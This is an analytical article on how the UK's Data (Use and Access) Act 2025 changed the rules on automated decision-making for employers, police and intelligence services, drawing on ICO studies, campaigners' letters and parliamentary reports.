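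The letter overstated parts of its case. Under Article 21, when someone objects, the controller must demonstrate compelling grounds for carrying on, but the letter said that people who object to automated decisions would have to prove that their right prevails over the controller's interests. It also said that the old law gave people only general information about a system's logic, although the Amsterdam court, in a case the letter cites, had ordered Uber and Ola to explain to drivers how their systems had reached decisions about them. Controllers must also still carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks, before using data in ways likely to put people at high risk, which gives them some reason to think about safeguards early.

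The letter's central point is harder to answer, and the regulator's own analysis supports it. The ICO accepts in its draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), that people often do not know when a computer has made a decision about them, what data it used or how it reached the result. It also says that when automated decisions go wrong, individuals often bear the consequences instead of the organisations that use the systems. A right to challenge these decisions works badly when the people who most need it may not know they have anything to challenge.

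### What the recruitment study found

The best evidence so far on how employers treat these duties is the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026. It draws on voluntary conversations with more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO did not audit, investigate or name them, or examine what happened to their applicants. Employers who volunteer to talk to a regulator are probably more careful than most, so the report may well overstate how well employers in general meet these duties.

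Employers mostly used the tools early in hiring, before any recruiter met the candidates. Some used them to score CVs and written applications. Others used behaviour games or psychometric tests, or analysed the language and tone of video interviews to predict personality. The ICO saw no employer using biometric data to detect emotions.

The main finding was that many of these employers were probably making automated decisions without realising it. They thought of their tools as support for human decisions, but no one meaningfully considered some of the candidates. This was most noticeable in rejections. An employer that wants to deal with thousands of applications quickly has little reason to pay a recruiter to study the ones at the bottom of the ranking.

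The ICO reported that the employers had not put the required safeguards in place because they did not think they were making automated decisions. Most of the privacy information was too vague, and some employers only referred candidates to a supplier's privacy policy. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* adds that employers focused on their general privacy notices and did not recognise the separate duty to inform people about decisions. Many already had ordinary procedures for contesting a hiring decision and having a human review it, which the ICO called a good basis to build on.

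Many employers had not fully assessed whether their tools were fair, though a few regularly reviewed the outcomes for bias. Some had not completed an impact assessment, and many of the assessments the ICO saw fell short of the legal minimum. Many employers also relied on consent or a contract as their lawful basis, which the ICO considers unlikely to be appropriate in most recruitment.

The study complicates the joint letter's argument. The employers talked to the ICO while the old ban still applied, yet many had evidently not worked out whether their systems decided alone, despite the early incentive that Marcus and colleagues saw in the ban. The ban may have worked better elsewhere, but in recruitment it seems to have had limited effect on employers who misclassified their own tools. The new safeguards have the same weakness, since an employer that makes this mistake will not offer them.

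The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) sets out what the regulator expects of employers. They should test regularly for bias, consider monthly reviews and ask suppliers about their own testing. They must tell candidates about automated decisions, how these work, and how to challenge one or request a human review. If they rely on human involvement, they must apply it consistently to every candidate at the same stage of hiring. The ICO also wrote to 16 organisations that were likely to be making automated decisions about candidates, and all committed to act on its recommendations.

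### How many people this affects

In 2024, 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, or about 44,000, reported making automated decisions, according to a government survey that the ICO cites. Among large firms, the share was 10%. The ICO suggests the figure is low because many organisations keep a human involved and call their systems "decision support". Its recruitment study found employers using that description wrongly, so the true number is probably higher.

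There is no reliable count of the people affected, but the ICO estimates the number is in the millions. Public Law Project's register listed 55 automated tools in public authorities by November 2025, and ten of them made decisions about legal rights, entitlements or matters of similar weight. In a government survey, 91% of adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input.

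The savings for business look small. The government expected the Act to cut the cost of legal advice on AI by about £4.7 million a year. The ICO estimates that reading its new guidance will cost each organisation £111, or about £4.9 million if all 44,000 businesses read it once. Neither figure includes the harm to people from wrong decisions or the value of faster ones, which was the main economic argument for the reform.

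### Enforcement so far

The ICO's guidance on automated decisions and the statutory code of practice were both still forthcoming on 13 November 2026, according to its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026). Ministers had promised in January 2025 to treat the code as an early priority. Until the final guidance appears, controllers have the draft and an older version, written for the repealed Article 22, which the ICO has kept available as a PDF. When it opened its consultation, the ICO said it would update its guide for the public "in due course".

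An applicant who gets no satisfactory answer from an employer can complain to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), but critics doubt this achieves much. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reported a threat of legal action against the ICO for "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints. Critics called its new system for sorting them a "digital bin". The accusation covers complaints of every kind but is particularly serious for automated decisions, because the new law relies heavily on individuals to raise problems.

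The Information Commission has the same role and powers as the ICO had and differs mainly in who runs it. A board now shares responsibility for decisions that used to rest with a single commissioner, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The board started work without a permanent chair.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants a much larger change. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the committee asked for a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. It called the existing law "patchy and confused" and said that gaps between regulators would leave some people harmed by AI without redress. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said people should "know when AI is being used in the decisions that affect you" (quoted in the committee's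 *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026)).

The committee also objected that technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Article 22C has a similar effect, because it places its duties on the controller. An employer must explain a candidate's score even if it bought the software and does not fully understand it. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the committee's 20 recommendations would put due diligence duties on developers as well.

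The government's response was due by 14 November 2026. It had not appeared when campaigners complained to the prime minister in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December.

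## The separate rules for police and intelligence services

When police, prosecutors and other bodies with law enforcement duties use personal data to fight crime, they follow Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 instead of the UK GDPR. A police force that uses software to sift job applicants still comes under the UK GDPR, like any other employer. Part 4 of the 2018 Act covers the intelligence services: MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

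Section 80 of the 2025 Act changed both Parts. It removed most of the ban on automated decisions by the police, as it did for everyone else, and let forces keep some of those decisions secret. It kept the ban for the intelligence services, but added a definition that makes the ban easy to avoid.

### What changed for the police

Under the original section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a police force could not make a significant decision by computer alone unless the law required or authorised it. If the force made one, it had to tell the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable under section 50. The person then had a month to ask the force to reconsider or to make a new decision that was not solely automated. The force had another month to comply and report the outcome.

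The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced these two sections with sections 50A to 50D, which mostly follow Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR.

| | Sections 49 and 50 | Sections 50A to 50D |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions using ordinary data | Only if the law required or authorised them | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Automated decisions using sensitive data | Only if the law required or authorised them | Only with explicit consent, or if the law requires or authorises them |
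| Effects that count | An adverse legal effect, or any significant effect | An adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect |
| Telling the person | Written notice as soon as reasonably practicable | Information with no time stated, which the force may sometimes withhold |
| Human review | If the person asked | If the person asks, or without a request where the force withholds the safeguards |

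How much the old bar restrained the police depends on what "authorised by law" means. Big Brother Watch expects forces to read the phrase very broadly and to rely on the common law and on statutes older than the technology, as several have done for live facial recognition. That is plausible, since the ICO interprets the same words in Article 22B broadly in its draft guidance. But the old bar, in section 49, used the phrase too. If the phrase is that easy to satisfy, the bar can't have stopped much, and the loss of guaranteed written notice is probably the bigger change.

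Big Brother Watch also objected that the police rules, unlike Article 22B, do not require a substantial public interest or exclude recognised legitimate interests. The first difference matters less than it seems, because Part 3 has its own conditions for any use of sensitive data. The second objection looks mistaken, because recognised legitimate interest is a lawful basis under the UK GDPR, while police working under Part 3 have to use that Part's own grounds.

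### A decision the person may never hear of

Suppose a police force's software uses phone records and number-plate camera readings to flag a man as probably delivering drugs, then adds him to a list of drivers whom patrols must stop on sight. Officers carry out the stops, but nobody considered his case before the software listed him. Repeated stops probably have a significant adverse effect on him, so listing him is an automated decision. Section 50B does not bar it if the records reveal nothing sensitive, such as his health or religion.

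The force would normally owe him the same four safeguards as any other controller, starting with information about the decision. Section 50C(3) lets it withhold all four if that is required for one of five reasons:

- to avoid obstructing an official or legal inquiry, investigation or procedure
- to avoid prejudicing the prevention, detection or prosecution of crime, or the carrying out of sentences
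- to protect public security
- to safeguard national security
- to protect the rights and freedoms of others

Here the force would argue that a warning would give the man time to destroy evidence. It has to show that his case requires secrecy, so it should not withhold the safeguards routinely.

In exchange, the force must reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. The Act sets no deadline in days. Three weeks later, after police have stopped the man six times, an officer checks the records and finds that the software had confused him with the car's previous owner.

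Section 50C does not expressly require the force to take the man off the list, tell him about the mistake or put right any harm, as Big Brother Watch pointed out. Other duties partly fill this gap. Part 3 requires police data to be accurate, so the force should correct its records, and a court would be unlikely to excuse officers who knew of the error and kept stopping him. But he can hardly complain or seek compensation if he doesn't know that an error caused the stops.

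The Act also leaves unclear whether the force must tell him later. Once the investigation is over, secrecy may no longer be "required", in which case the safeguards arguably apply again. But the force could argue that it has already done its review and owes him nothing more.

### The tipping-off argument

The UK government defended the exemption in its human rights memorandum on the bill. It said that police rarely made automated decisions, and that the duty to inform people whenever they did "could tip off people that they are subject to investigation". The exemption would let a force review the decision afterwards instead of informing the person at the time. The government accepted that its reforms might increase the number of automated decisions.

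This is a good argument for some exemption, because section 50 made no exception for live investigations. But it does not explain why the police also needed the general bar lifted, since ministers could have kept section 49 and added an exemption to section 50. The five reasons for secrecy also cover much more than the risk of tipping off suspects.

Big Brother Watch replied that the government aimed to permit secret automated decisions by the police, and called this "an affront to justice". It had found in earlier research, including on the welfare system, that public bodies often use broad exemptions to keep their data processing secret. It also quoted Lord Holmes of Richmond, who asked the Lords how people could assert their rights if they did not know AI had been involved. The group went too far in saying such decisions could take place with "no safeguards", since the later human review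 is a safeguard and may even help people who would never have asked for a review.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, warned in its *Opinion 27/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) that a late human review, or a loose reading of what the human must do, could lead to inadequate scrutiny. It pointed to a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data in which the EU's Court of Justice required human review before the authorities acted on an automated match. The British exemption allows the review to come afterwards.

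The board urged the European Commission to assess the exemption before deciding whether police data could keep flowing to Britain. The Commission renewed that permission, along with the one for general data, in December 2025 (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025).

### The letter to the Home Secretary

On 21 March 2025, Big Brother Watch, 24 other organisations and five academics wrote to the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, and the Science Secretary, Peter Kyle. The organisations included Amnesty International, Liberty, Open Rights Group and Public Law Project.

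Statewatch's *Law enforcement use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) applies the campaigners' warnings about postcodes, inferred emotions and accents to the police. To challenge such an automated decision, people who did discover it would have to prove discrimination or a breach of the public sector's equality duty. The signatories asked the two ministers to press colleagues to fix the bill but proposed no wording.

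The letter claims that a force could use the exemption to disregard the safeguards if it "deems" that an automated decision may protect public or national security. It omits that the exemption must be required and that a human has to reconsider the decision.

The signatories cited four policing tools as warnings. On the available descriptions, all four informed officers or guided their work and did not make significant decisions about people alone:

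- HART predicted whether someone would reoffend, partly from their postcode, to "inform charging decisions".
- PredPol helped forces allocate resources by postcode, so it made predictions about places and not about named people.
- Live facial recognition compares passing faces with a watchlist and alerts officers, who decide whether to stop anyone.
- The Gangs Matrix was a Metropolitan Police database of suspected gang members. The letter says it disproportionately affected innocent young black men.

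Sections 49 and 50 would therefore have done little about these tools, unless officers just followed the software. The tools are better evidence that police technology can be biased than that the old bar protected people from it. The signatories' concern about future tools is stronger, because a force that uses a risk score to advise an officer can now consider letting the system decide without the officer, provided it uses only ordinary data and the safeguards or the later review are in place.

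Facial recognition is different because using biometric data to identify people counts as sensitive processing. A force would need explicit consent or legal authority to let it trigger significant decisions automatically. According to the letter, seven forces already treat the common law and a patchwork of older statutes as enough authority to use the technology with officers involved.

### The intelligence services' new definition

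Section 96 still bars the intelligence services from making decisions that significantly affect someone entirely by computer. The exceptions are also unchanged and apply when the law requires or authorises the decision, the person consents, or the decision is a step towards or under a contract with them. The old section 97 in *Part 4 Intelligence services processing* (2018) required a service relying on legal authority to notify the person, who had a month to ask for reconsideration, and that duty remains.

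The 2025 Act changed the definition of an automated decision. Under section 96(4) of the current Data Protection Act 2018, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human a chance to accept, reject or influence it. If a human has that chance, the decision is not entirely automated, even if they don't use it.

Big Brother Watch illustrated the problem with a hypothetical vetting system that analyses a contractor's finances and travel and flags her as a security risk. The flag waits on an officer's screen for 24 hours, with buttons to accept or reject it. The officer never opens it, so the system withdraws her clearance and she loses her job. Under the UK GDPR or the police rules, this would be an automated decision because no human considered it, but under Part 4 it isn't one because the officer could have rejected the flag. Neither the bar on automated decisions nor the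 duty to notify her therefore applies.

The group compared this to a cookie banner that nobody has to click. A court might still require the opportunity to be real, for instance if the officer had two seconds to check each of a thousand flags. But Parliament wrote "meaningful" into section 80's tests for everyone else and left it out here, which makes it hard to argue that an opportunity counts only if it is used.

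The government's human rights memorandum explains the changes to Article 22 and the police rules, but its discussion of automated decisions does not cover sections 96 and 97. A later summary, the UK government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025 data protection and privacy changes*, says some of the amendments to Parts 3 and 4 mirror the UK GDPR for consistency. The new definition does not mirror the UK GDPR, and secrecy does not fully explain the difference, because Part 4 already had an exemption for cases where national security required one. Under the new definition, a service can avoid the rules without needing that exemption.

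When Parliament debated the original Act in 2017, Baroness Williams, then a Home Office minister, said the services might use automated processing as a kind of triage, to narrow down a field of inquiry. The resulting decision might be to search the services' systems further, which arguably had a significant effect on the person. Big Brother Watch thinks this kind of decision needs real human judgement. The group acknowledges in its briefing that the services must still assess whether their use of someone's data is necessary and proportionate.

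The group misread one part of the bill. It said in its briefing that clause 80 would remove section 96(6), under which a decision with legal effects counts as significant, and that the meaning of "significant" would then be unclear. There was no section 96(6). The Act removed section 97(6) and extended an identical rule in section 96(3) to cover section 97, so decisions with legal effects still count as significant under both sections.

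The looser definition can also apply to the police. The 2025 Act lets the Home Secretary designate joint operations in which a police force works with an intelligence service under Part 4, if national security requires it. In a designated operation, a decision would fall outside the rules on automated decisions if an officer had the chance to step in, even if the officer didn't use it. The government said that a single set of rules would make joint work easier, and that the regulator's involvement would provide independent scrutiny. The EDPB accepted that the conditions for designation were significant restrictions, but asked the Commission to check that forces did not apply Part 4 to ordinary policing.

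### Since February 2026

There is little public information on how the police have used their new freedom. The ICO's summary for law enforcement agencies, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)* (2025, updated 19 June 2026), says they can make significant automated decisions "in more circumstances". It presents the later human review as a new safeguard, but gives no example of a force that has relied on it.

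Police forces also had to work with outdated guidance. In July 2026, five months after sections 49 and 50 were repealed, the ICO's *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making* still described them, although the page carried a notice that it was under review. It said adverse automated decisions were "rarely used" in law enforcement and unlikely to have many operational implications.

Police forces could be making such decisions even if no cases are known. People who are never told about a decision have no reason to challenge it, and section 50C does not require forces to publish how often they withhold the safeguards.
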